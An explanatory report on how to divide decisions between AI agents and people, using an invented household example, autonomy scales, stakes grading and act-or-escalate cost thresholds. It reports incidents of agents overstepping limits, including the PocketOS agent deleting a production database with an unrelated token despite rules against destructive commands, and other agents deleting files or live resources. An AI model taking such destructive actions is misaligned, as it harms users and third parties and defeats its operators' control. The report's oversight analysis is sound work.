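# Where to Draw the Line Between AI Agent Autonomy and Human Decision-Making in High-Stakes Settings

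## Agents, decisions and degrees of human involvement

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools to take actions, such as paying a bill or changing a file, as well as giving answers. Agents can now carry out long tasks with nobody watching each step, so whoever deploys one has to settle which decisions it makes, which it passes to a person and which it never makes. The line between the agent's decisions and the person's matters most in high-stakes settings, where a wrong decision can harm someone's health or deprive them of their savings or legal rights.

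Researchers and companies disagree on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two company definitions. OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", emphasizes the result. Anthropic's emphasizes control over the method, describing agents as language models (the systems behind chatbots) that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Neither definition covers when an agent will ask the user a question, and users can misjudge this. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over, and hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how far the agent would go. A broad definition is enough for deciding where to draw the line between agent autonomy and human decision-making. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald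 and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as any software system that contains one or more AI models and acts in some environment.

### Acting and advising

In an invented example, Joan is 81 and lives alone, and her daughter Carol lives two hours away. They have given an agent access to Joan's email, bank account and calendar, and to the website where her doctors post results and appointments.

Suppose Joan asks an ordinary chatbot whether her electricity bill looks right, and the answer is wrong. The mistake has no effect until Joan acts on it, and she may first notice that the meter reading is off. An agent with her bank login would pay the bill without anyone checking it, unless someone had designed a step for human review. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast between systems that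 only generate content and agents that plan and carry out actions as they go, such as sending a message to a particular recipient.

Each action also changes the situation the agent faces next. If an overpayment empties Joan's checking account, the agent moves money out of savings to cover the rent, and both the overpayment and the transfer then need correcting. Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can compound in this way over many steps when nobody intervenes.

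*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) sorts an agent's reach into five levels. At the lowest, the agent only reasons over text that a person supplies. The next three levels add safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, and changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft or a pending record. Payments, final submissions and changes to official records are at the highest level because they are hard to undo. Safin and Balta insist that reversibility is a property of the action, regardless of who authorized it. Human approval may make a bad transfer less likely, but it does not make the money easier to recover.

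### Autonomy, capability and permission

Autonomy is how far an agent's designers have set it up to act without a person's involvement. Capability is what the agent can do, and permission is what its owner allows it to do. An agent can be high on one of these and low on another, but they are easy to confuse because the agents in the news tend to be high on all three.

Feng and colleagues show this with two agents. One has only a calculator and works through large volumes of sums in the background all day, unsupervised. It has high autonomy but can affect almost nothing. The other has many tools and stops to ask its user for feedback, so it has less autonomy and far more reach, which they call "agency". In Joan's house, the first might be a program that totals her spending every night, and the second an agent that can move her money but asks before each payment. Most people would rightly worry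 more about the second, although it is less autonomous.

Permission is distinct from both capability and autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, treats a capability assessment as an upper bound on what a system could do. What the system may do in a given setting depends on a separate decision about whether the risk is acceptable. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes permission from autonomy, since a system may have permission to take part in an action without the freedom to complete it alone. At its lowest level, A0, the system only observes. At A1 it recommends, at A2 it acts after a person approves, at A3 it acts alone within set bounds, and at A4 it can also delegate to other systems. An agent with access to Joan's bank account could operate at A2 or A3, so giving it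 the login doesn't settle when it should ask for approval.

Safin and Balta accept that autonomy and reach are separate settings but argue that the two are coupled in practice. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances a person gets to correct it, so its reach has to be limited to what it can handle reliably by itself. They see a good case for an agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings, because it cannot alter any record, and for a powerful agent whose operator triggers every step. They find it hardest to deploy an agent that runs a whole procurement process and writes to official records throughout while a person only monitors it. The two positions are largely compatible, since a designer can set autonomy and reach separately even though some combinations are a bad idea.

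### Three ways to describe a person's involvement

The oldest of the well-known scales comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance, and proposed ten levels for dividing the work between person and computer. The table lists the levels as later writers usually reproduce them and illustrates each with Joan's electricity bill.

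| Level | The computer's part | Joan's electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Joan reads the bill and pays it herself |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The agent lists every date and account she could use |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agent picks out the two or three sensible ones |
| 4 | Recommends one | The agent suggests paying in full on Friday |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The agent pays once Carol says yes |
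| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The agent pays at noon tomorrow unless Carol stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The agent pays and sends Carol a receipt |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | The agent pays; Carol finds out if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it judges a report necessary | The agent pays and may or may not mention it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | The agent pays, or doesn't, and Carol has no say |

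A person is "in the loop" when the action waits for that person's decision, as it does up to level 5 in the table. A person is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. Level 6 is the clearest case, and level 7 qualifies if the bank can still recall the payment. The practical difference is that if Carol does nothing, the bill stays unpaid when she is in the loop, but the agent pays it when she is on the loop. Neither arrangement guarantees that she is paying attention, and people often review badly.

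The ten levels form a single scale, so more automation always appears to mean less human involvement. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the electricity bill, the agent might fetch the bill and compare it with last winter's usage without help, recommend a payment date for Carol to accept or change, and send the money only with her approval. A high level of automation at the first two stages leaves Carol's control intact and, if anything, makes her choice better informed. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do and can create new coordination work. Their main criterion for choosing a level was its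 effect on human performance, followed by the automation's reliability and the severity of its consequences.

Feng and colleagues start from the person's side and name five roles for the user. As an operator, Carol runs the whole business of the bills and the agent helps when she calls on it. As a collaborator she splits the work with the agent, perhaps keeping a disputed gas bill for herself, and can take over any part at any time. As a consultant she no longer has the wheel: the agent plans the month's payments and asks for her preferences, and she steers by sending it messages. As an approver she hears from the agent only when it cannot get past something alone, such as a missing password, a failure, or a consequential action that needs her sign-off. As an observer she can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all. (Safin and Balta, who adapt the same five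 levels, let the observer intervene.)

To show that the user's role is a design choice, Feng and colleagues traced one hypothetical request through all five levels, keeping the model, tools and computer the same. The request was for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The step from consultant to approver is important but easy to miss. The agent may ask a user acting as consultant what she wants from the report, whereas it asks an approver to accept or reject a bullet-pointed format it has already picked. The approver still has the final say on the format, but the agent has decided which question to put to her.

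Suppose the agent handles the electricity bill from start to finish but needs Carol's approval before any money moves. Sheridan and Verplank's scale puts this arrangement at level 5, the middle. In the four-stage model, gathering and analyzing information are highly automated, and a person checks the choice before the agent carries it out. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, Carol is an approver, which corresponds to the second-highest of five levels of agent autonomy. The levels differ because Sheridan and Verplank's scale grades a single decision, while Feng and colleagues' scheme grades how a person and an agent work together across a whole task. A claim that a product "runs at level 4" is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor names the scale, and a plain description of which steps wait for whose approval is usually more useful than either number.

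### Why one level for a whole system is too coarse

The same agent finds a message from Joan's hospital asking her to choose on its website between a hip replacement in March and continued physiotherapy and painkillers. The agent has the access to select either option, and doing so is no harder than paying her electricity bill. It may safely pay the bill because Joan's bank records show what a normal one looks like and the supplier will credit an overpayment. It should not choose her treatment, because no record shows whether she would rather accept the dangers of an operation at 81 or live with a painful hip, and nobody can undo the surgery.

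A single autonomy setting for the whole system works badly here. If it is strict enough for decisions about the hip, Carol will also have to approve the water bill, but if it is loose enough for the water bill, the agent may book an operation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats autonomy as something to choose for each class of task. Carol can also set it separately for each of the four stages. For example, the agent can collect Joan's scans and lay out what each option involves with hardly any supervision, and leave the choice entirely to Joan.

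An overall level still has one good use, as a ceiling. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would certify the highest level at which a given agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. Other developers could use the certificate to learn what to expect from the agent, but Carol could not use it to work out which of this week's decisions should come to her.

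An agent escalates when it stops and passes a decision to a person. Safin and Balta distinguish escalation from a checkpoint, a pause that the designer fixes in advance and that occurs however confident the agent is. Holding every batch of payments for a person to review on Friday is a checkpoint, while stopping to ask a person about an electricity bill that has tripled is escalation. Escalation lets an agent handle ordinary cases alone and hand over unusual ones, but it depends on the agent recognizing which cases are unusual. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, since it can be difficult to tell which actions are consequential.

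Some evidence suggests that people like the mixed arrangement. Zhang and colleagues had 450 people use an agent that spoke for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. One version asked for approval before sending each message, another sent every message without asking, and a third asked only when a separate model detected potentially sensitive information. People with the third version reported less concern about privacy, more trust and a greater sense of control than those who approved every message. They were also better at identifying leaks of private information. The study is evidence against the assumption that more approvals always mean more control, but it took each person only about 15 minutes and involved no money or medicine, so it is weak evidence for any particular rule about Joan's bank account.

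### Expected cost, and the order of work

Whether a question is worth asking depends partly on its expected cost. The expected cost of a choice is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. For the electricity bill, with invented figures:

- Pay without asking: a 1% chance of a wrong payment × $200 to put it right = $2.
- Ask Carol first: five minutes of her time, every time = $4.

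Paying without asking is cheaper here. If the chance of a wrong payment rises to 5%, the first line comes to $10 and the agent should ask. The calculation assumes that Carol catches every error that reaches her, which is optimistic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the same reasoning to autonomy as a whole and sets the right level of autonomy where expected harm and the cost of review balance. For the hip decision, even setting the numbers is difficult, because how bad a wrong choice would be depends on how Joan herself weighs pain, danger and independence.

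Deciding where to draw the line begins with listing the decisions inside a task and the stakes of each, since nobody can judge whether to ask about a decision they have not noticed. The next step is to work out when asking is worthwhile. Some decisions, called reserved decisions, may have to stay with a person regardless of that calculation, however confident or accurate the agent is. The usual candidates are choices about how much risk to accept, competing priorities and personal values. The law and the developers' own rules reserve others. The person's part also has to work in practice, because reserving a decision for Carol achieves little if she approves whatever appears on her phone. The line will need to move as the agent and the household change, and Carol will need some way to test whether it is in the right place.

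## Listing the decisions in a task and grading their stakes

Suppose Carol tells the agent to "keep on top of Mom's prescriptions". The agent has to decide when to reorder, which pharmacy to use, whether to accept a substitute when the usual brand is out of stock, and what to do if the doctor's latest letter gives a different dose from the label on the bottle. Carol would probably let the agent decide when to reorder without hesitation, but want to hear about the conflicting doses.

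How finely to split a task depends partly on what people can check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and agents should hand work to one another, recommends dividing a task until somebody can verify the result of each part. "Look after Mom's health" is too broad, but "Reorder the blood-pressure tablets" is small enough because Carol can compare the order with the prescription. Splitting doesn't make everything checkable. For the choice about Joan's hip, the agent can look up operation dates, complication rates and recovery times, but none of these facts settles what she would rather live with. Under the proposal, whoever delegates a task marks some parts of it for a person, and this choice is an obvious candidate.

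The list has to include what the agent's access allows as well as what its owner has asked for. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described how Claude, Anthropic's AI system, deleted William Baude's current syllabus and a year of his lecture notes, which he later recovered through Dropbox. Nobody listing the decisions involved in renumbering pages would have included deleting lecture notes. Joan's bank login may let the agent add a new payee or close an account, so both belong on the list even though Carol has never mentioned either.

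### Six questions about each decision

**How bad would a mistake be?** Tomašev and colleagues call this criticality, one of eleven task characteristics they name. The more critical the decision, the stronger the case for involving a person. It helps to write down an answer for both the usual mistake and the worst plausible one. With the electricity bill, the usual mistake is a small overpayment, and the worst is paying a fraudster who emails to say the supplier has "changed its bank details".

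**Can anyone undo it?** Tomašev and colleagues sort actions by reversibility, much as Safin and Balta do, and list deleting a database and sending an email as hard to undo. They would give agents standing permission for routine, low-criticality work that is easy to reverse. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, they would grant access only while the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate. If a reversible step fails, the system can automatically pass it to another agent, but a failure in an irreversible, critical task should stop the work or bring in a person.

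**Who bears the mistake?** None of the eleven characteristics covers this directly, and it deserves its own place because the person who approves an action may not be the one who suffers from it. If Carol picks a bad care home, Joan has to live there. For cases where one agent passes work to another, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. That would settle who is liable, but compensation cannot undo a week of missed tablets for Joan.

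**Can anyone check the result?** The agent can have more freedom when its results are easy to check, because errors come to light. When checking is hard, Tomašev and colleagues call for either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight. It also matters how soon the result can be checked. Carol can check a pharmacy order before the parcel leaves, but it may take ten years to learn whether an investment was wise.

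**How much time is there?** Duration, on the DeepMind list, means how long the task takes. Long tasks need monitoring because circumstances change. How long a decision can wait for an answer is a separate matter, and waiting can cause harm. If Joan's tablets run out on Thursday and Carol is on a flight, an agent that stops and waits for Carol causes a missed dose. Tomašev and colleagues note that urgent situations need a response planned beforehand, so Carol should decide in advance what the agent does when she doesn't reply.

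**Is success a matter of fact or preference?** Whether a bill matches the meter is a question of fact, but whether Joan would rather live near her daughter or her friends is a question of preference. Tomašev and colleagues say that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify what counts as good, often over several rounds. When the stakes are low, the agent needn't ask about a preference each time and can, for example, keep buying the tea Joan bought last month.

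The six remaining characteristics matter more for how the agent does its share. A complex task may contain further decisions and need splitting again. Uncertainty is a reason to use escalation rather than checkpoints. Contextuality, meaning how much background and private information the task requires, affects what the agent should see. An agent ordering tablets needs Joan's prescription, but not her whole medical file. Resource requirements include tools and data access, and each new login adds more that can go wrong. Constraints, such as legal limits, can rule out an option for the agent altogether. Cost, by contrast, can be a reason for fewer safeguards. For brief tasks with low criticality and high certainty, Tomašev and colleagues would skip the elaborate ones because the overhead could exceed the value of the task.

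Their scheme is a proposal based on research into human organizations, so it gives good reasons to ask these questions but doesn't measure how much harm asking them prevents. An incident two months after its publication shows what can happen when nobody asks one of the questions.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing). According to Crane's account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had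 created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data from separate disaster backups. Its chief executive told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

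Someone would have caught this by asking whether a deletion could be undone if made through the exact route the agent would use. Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that a person who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately and could not be undone. Someone who graded "delete a volume" by looking at the website would have wrongly marked it reversible for the agent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

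Asking who bears the mistake would have raised the grade further, since the car rental firms and their customers had no part in the decision to use an agent. But a correct grade would not have been enough by itself, because Crane's project rules already told the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked. He concluded that written instructions cannot be the only layer of safety and that the tools must enforce the limits, for example through tokens that cannot delete anything. Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have had such a token. Crane wrote that every token had full power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed but conceded that the setup page made the broadest one the easiest to create.

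Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. This is weak evidence about the cause because a model's stated reasoning does not always match what happened inside it, as Tomašev and colleagues note. Railway confirmed the command, so the deletion itself is not in doubt.

### Six household decisions, graded

The table applies the six questions to decisions that Joan's agent might face. The grades are invented and belong to her circumstances.

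| Decision | Harm from a serious mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears it? | Can anyone check it? | Time available | Fact or preference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a utility bill | Low: usually under $200 | Mostly; the supplier credits overpayments | Joan | Yes, against the meter and past bills | Two weeks | Fact |
| Dispute a $60 card charge | Low: a lost refund or a false complaint | Mostly; she can withdraw it | Joan and the shop | Mostly, from receipts and by asking Joan | Several weeks | Mostly fact |
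| Reorder medicine | High: missed or wrong doses | The order, yes; the doses, no | Joan | Yes, against the prescription | Days | Fact |
| Move savings into shares | High: a large loss late in life | Only by selling at that day's price | Joan, and Carol if the money runs short | The trade, yes; its wisdom, not for years | Months | Both |
| Choose between two care homes | High: daily unhappiness or poor care | Partly; another move is costly and upsetting | Joan, then Carol | Fees and inspections, yes; whether Joan will settle, no | Weeks | Mostly preference |
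| Accept or refuse a hip replacement | Very high: complications, or years of pain | Surgery, no; refusal, usually for a while | Joan | The medical facts, yes; the best choice for her, only in part | Weeks | Both |

A single grade for "stakes" would mislead, as the medicine row shows. A wrong order could harm Joan badly, yet the decision is factual and easy to check, and delay is itself dangerous. The decision therefore suits an agent that reorders on its own within tight limits and escalates if the dose has changed. In the savings row, an easy check could mislead, because the agent can confirm within seconds that it bought the right shares at the right price without establishing whether Joan should own shares at all.

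Accepting surgery and refusing it also get different grades for reversibility, although they answer the same question. Doing nothing needs a grade like any other option. If Joan presses "refuse" on the hospital website, she can usually ask again, which makes refusing seem cautious, but she may lose the chance to have surgery if she loses her place on a waiting list or her health declines.

These grades depend on Joan's circumstances. If she relied on an electric oxygen machine, an unpaid electricity bill could endanger her life, and the first row's grade would be closer to the third's. The agent can draft the list, but it may not know about such a machine, which is a reason for Joan and Carol to set the grades themselves.

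The decisions about the bill, the disputed charge and the medicine are factual enough that the next step is to calculate how sure the agent must be before it acts. The decisions about the savings, the care home and the hip depend partly on what Joan wants, which nobody can look up.

### A simpler grid, and where it misleads

The AI Decision Matrix, from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), grades each decision only on ambiguity and risk, so it is easier to apply than six grades when a company has thousands of decisions to sort. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) defines ambiguity as how clearly data determines the answer, and risk as the consequences of getting it wrong. It illustrates the four resulting types of decision with One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than fifty agents in operation in early 2026.

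| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **High ambiguity** | *Exploratory*: people and AI experiment together. Agents suggest marketing ideas and staff pick the ones that fit. | *Strategic*: people lead and AI supports them. Agents analyze the network and people decide how to manage its power. |
| **Low ambiguity** | *Routine*: AI acts and a person watches for patterns. An agent turns marketers' requests into customer lists. | *Consequential*: AI acts within strict limits and people handle exceptions. Agents upgrade customers' plans. |

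Decisions in the consequential cell are high risk, but a person does not have to approve all of them. One New Zealand's leaders decided that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and used that fixed limit to determine which customer interactions to automate and which need a person. Agents now resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app. The company starts each agent with a small group of customers and names a business owner who is accountable for the results. Joan's medicine would go in the same cell, with "never change the dose" as the fixed limit.

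Sebastian and colleagues based the matrix on about 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies, so it is a useful record of how large firms divide decisions. It is a poor source on how often that division fails, because the executives were describing their own projects. The briefing also gives no error rates for the four cells.

The risk axis also combines two of the six questions, impact and reversibility. Low-risk decisions are those that have little impact and can be reversed. This leaves no clear place for a minor but permanent decision, such as sending a tactless email to Joan's sister, or for a large transfer between Joan's own accounts that she can reverse in a minute. After PocketOS, it seems unwise to average reversibility with impact.

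Rare catastrophes are harder still. Neither axis measures how likely a mistake is, so a decision tends to get the grade of its usual error. Bill payment goes into the routine cell, and the fraudster with the new bank details goes in with it. Adding a likelihood axis, as traditional risk matrices do, helps less than one might expect. Take two invented hazards for Joan:

- A 10% chance of a $50 billing error has an expected cost of $5.
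- A 0.1% chance of losing $40,000 in savings has an expected cost of $40.

A grid could easily rate the first "likely but minor" and the second "rare but severe", and color both medium, although the second is eight times as costly on average. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such grids can give very different risks the same rating and can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones severe. Household finances often follow that pattern.

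Specialists disagree about the remedy. Krisper (2021) lists 24 problems in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* and would replace the grids with fully numerical methods. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries, acknowledges several of the same weaknesses but still strongly recommends risk matrices, partly because they are easy to use. A grid is good enough for Joan and Carol's first sort, as long as they separately grade any decision whose worst plausible mistake would be ruinous.

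Splitting a task into decisions can make its stakes look lower than they are. The same review points out that describing risks in more detail produces more of them, each with a lower rating. Suppose the agent may give up to $15 to any charity appeal like those Joan has supported before. Each gift is routine, but four $15 gifts a week come to $3,120 a year, which Joan might well want to discuss. The fix is to list the total as a separate decision, "charity gifts this month", with a cap above which the agent must ask.

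Small steps can also change what a later step does. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, alexeyondata, a developer who runs online courses, describes letting Claude clean up some duplicate cloud resources in February 2026. Partway through, the agent unpacked an old file that listed the real course platform and replaced the current list with it. It then proposed a command to destroy everything listed. He had not noticed the swap, thought the command "looked logical", and let it run. The command took down the live platform and deleted two and a half years of student work, and Amazon needed 24 hours to restore the database. Before the swap, the same command would have removed only what was on the duplicates' list. A grade given at the start of a task can therefore be out of date by the end, so someone needs to check what an irreversible action will affect immediately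 before the agent takes it.

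## Calculating when an agent should act and when it should ask

Joan's electricity bill has arrived, and her agent can either pay it or ask Carol first. The choice depends on the cost of asking (c), the cost of a wrong payment (w) and the probability that the payment is right (p). Assume for now that Carol always knows the correct answer, so that asking costs c and nothing more. Acting costs nothing when the agent is right and w when it is wrong, which makes its expected cost (1 − p) × w. The agent should act when that is no more than the cost of asking:

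(1 − p) × w ≤ c, which rearranges to p ≥ 1 − c/w

The threshold is 1 − c/w. If Carol's time costs $4 and a wrong payment costs $200, the threshold is 1 − 4/200 = 0.98, so the agent should pay if it is at least 98% likely to be right and escalate otherwise. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided that p is accurate.

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of a mistake. For the disputed $60 card charge, the threshold is 1 − 4/60, or about 0.93. If a wrong medicine order could lead to $20,000 of hospital care, the threshold is 0.9998. An agent that gets 99.9% of these orders right should still spend $4 on asking, because its mistakes would cost an average of $20 per order. The agent can reorder tablets alone only because it can check each order against the prescription,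 which rules out nearly all errors. Asking which tea to buy costs more than buying the wrong one, so the threshold is below zero and the agent should never ask.

### When the person can be wrong too

Carol makes mistakes as well. If she is right with probability h, and her mistakes cost as much as the agent's, then asking costs her time plus the chance of her own error, c + (1 − h) × w. The agent should act when

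(1 − p) × w ≤ c + (1 − h) × w, which simplifies to p ≥ h − c/w

If Carol is right 97% of the time, the threshold for the electricity bill falls from 0.98 to 0.95. At exactly 0.95, the two options cost the same:

- Pay without asking: 5% × $200 = $10.
- Ask Carol: $4 + 3% × $200 = $10.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small AI model that can hand its work to a larger one. The derivation assumes that the helper's accuracy doesn't depend on how hard the case looks to the agent. In a household, the two are often related. A skillful forgery could fool both the agent and Carol, while a bill that puzzles the agent may be obvious to her because Joan mentioned on the phone that she had switched suppliers. The h in the formula should therefore be Carol's accuracy on the odd bills that the agent would send her.

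The formula also implies that the agent should do more alone if Carol is worse at checking. If she were right only 90% of the time, the threshold would drop to 0.88, since poor advice isn't worth much. But Carol may be getting bills wrong because the agent sends her too little information to judge them, and a better message could cost less than the extra errors.

### What overconfidence costs

Everything so far treats p as known. In practice the agent has to estimate it, and the estimate can be wrong. Suppose the agent reports 0.98 for every normal-looking bill but is right only 90% of the time. Over 100 bills, with Carol always right:

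- The agent's own figure predicts 2 wrong payments, costing $400.
- It actually makes 10 wrong payments, costing $2,000.
- Asking Carol every time would have cost $400.

The overconfidence costs $16 a bill. Underconfidence also wastes money, but less. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time but reports 95% confidence would ask about every bill, at $4 each, even though paying without asking would cost only $1 on average. A needless question wastes at most $4, while an unwise payment can waste nearly $200.

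DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias works like a change in the threshold. An agent that overstates its chances by 0.08 behaves as if Carol had set the threshold at 0.90. Shaikh proves that, at the correct threshold, the average excess cost is at most w times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. Here that limit is $200 × 0.08 = $16, exactly what the overconfident agent loses. Shaikh concludes that a better estimate of p helps more than a more elaborate rule for using it.

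The worst cases are those in which the agent is wrong but nothing seems wrong. Shaikh simulated them by giving some failing cases the same signals as successful ones. Disguising 30% of the failures this way reduced overall accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. Although the agent needed more help, it escalated fewer cases, 37% instead of 47%.

### Where the rule comes from

Chow published this threshold in 1970 as a rule for when a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, should decline to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets the cost of an error to 1 and the cost of declining to c, so the classifier should decline when the probability that its best guess is right is 1 − c or less. The household formula is Chow's rule with the costs in dollars. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), adds an upper limit for questions with two possible answers.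 A coin toss would be right half the time, so declining is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error. For example, if a mistake would cost $200, asking a yes-or-no question to avoid it is never worth more than $100 of Carol's time.

Chow's classifier could only answer or decline. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied similar reasoning to a program that acted for its user. LookOut, built at Microsoft, read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes: acting or doing nothing when the user wanted help, and acting or doing nothing when the user didn't. Acting and doing nothing have the same expected value at one probability, and above it the program should act. LookOut could also ask, so it did nothing at a low probability, asked whether the user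 wanted an appointment at a middling one, and opened the calendar and filled in the details at a high one.

LookOut had another option that is useful for Joan. When it could not work out the exact date of a meeting, it showed the most likely week and let the user choose the day. Horvitz's principle was to do less but do it correctly. An agent that isn't sure about a bill can likewise prepare the payment and leave it unsent, which saves Carol most of the work without risking the $200.

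Later research made the helper's accuracy part of the calculation. Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer" in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag developed it in 2020. In this approach, a system learns to make predictions while also learning which cases to pass to a human expert. It can learn, in effect, that h varies from case to case. Carol may be better than the agent at spotting a charge her mother would never have made, but worse at checking a tariff calculation. The agent might therefore be right to ask her about one bill and handle another itself, even if p is the same for both.

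### Delay and limited attention

Asking takes time as well as effort. Suppose the bill is due tomorrow, the supplier charges $30 for late payment, and there is a one-in-five chance that Carol won't reply before then. The expected late fee is $6, which raises the cost of asking from $4 to $10. With h at 0.97, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.92. For tablets that are about to run out, waiting can do more harm than ordering a second packet by mistake, so the agent should not ask.

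Carol's attention is also limited. If she will answer only one question today, asking about one thing means not asking about another. The agent should then choose the question whose answer would save the most, which is (h − p) × w, and that may not be the one it is least sure about. For example:

- A disputed $60 card charge, p = 0.60: (0.97 − 0.60) × $60 = about $22.
- A $5,000 payment to a roofer whose bank details have changed, p = 0.95: (0.97 − 0.95) × $5,000 = $100.

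The agent should ask about the roofer, although it is much surer of that payment.

An agent can take most steps in a long task without asking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the agent's workspace. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Requiring approval for every action would have produced 98 questions, while applying the threshold only to actions with outside effects would have produced at most two, including the one about the message.

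### Whether models follow the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions that people had already made. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A prediction counted as right if it matched the recorded outcome. They used a fifth dataset, of moral dilemmas, as a robustness check.

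Each test had two turns. In the first, the model made a prediction, usually with a hint that gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases. For applicants with high credit scores, for example, the hint could be that "91% of applications were approved." In the second, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy in the hint to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

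The table lists the results, and its last column gives the cost ratio at which each threshold would be correct, calculated with the formula. For Joan's bill, the cost ratio is 50, because an error costs $200 and a question costs $4.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Correct if an error costs this many times as much as a question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | About 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | About 2 |
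| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | About 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | About 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | About 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | About 12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No ratio is high enough |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No ratio is high enough |

A threshold over 100% comes from fitting a straight line to the results, and means the model would escalate more often than not even if it were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicts its threshold. The thresholds of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano differ by 38 percentage points, although both models come from the same developer.

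The models had no information about costs in this part of the experiment, so none of these thresholds is a mistake in itself. They are defaults that people get without choosing them when they deploy a model. If Carol switched models and changed nothing else, she might go from hearing about almost every bill to hearing about almost none.

The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its accuracy from how often it then escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of 304 pairings of a model with a type of case. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual averages were between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an estimate of 80% against an actual 78%, but only because large errors canceled out. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage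 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some toxic comments. These estimates are indirect, and some of the curves used to infer them are noisy, so the individual figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

Telling models how bad an error is compared with asking a question helped some more than others. If an error is four times as bad, a model should act only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. The next table shows how often two of the models chose correctly between acting and asking.

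| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before the decision | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

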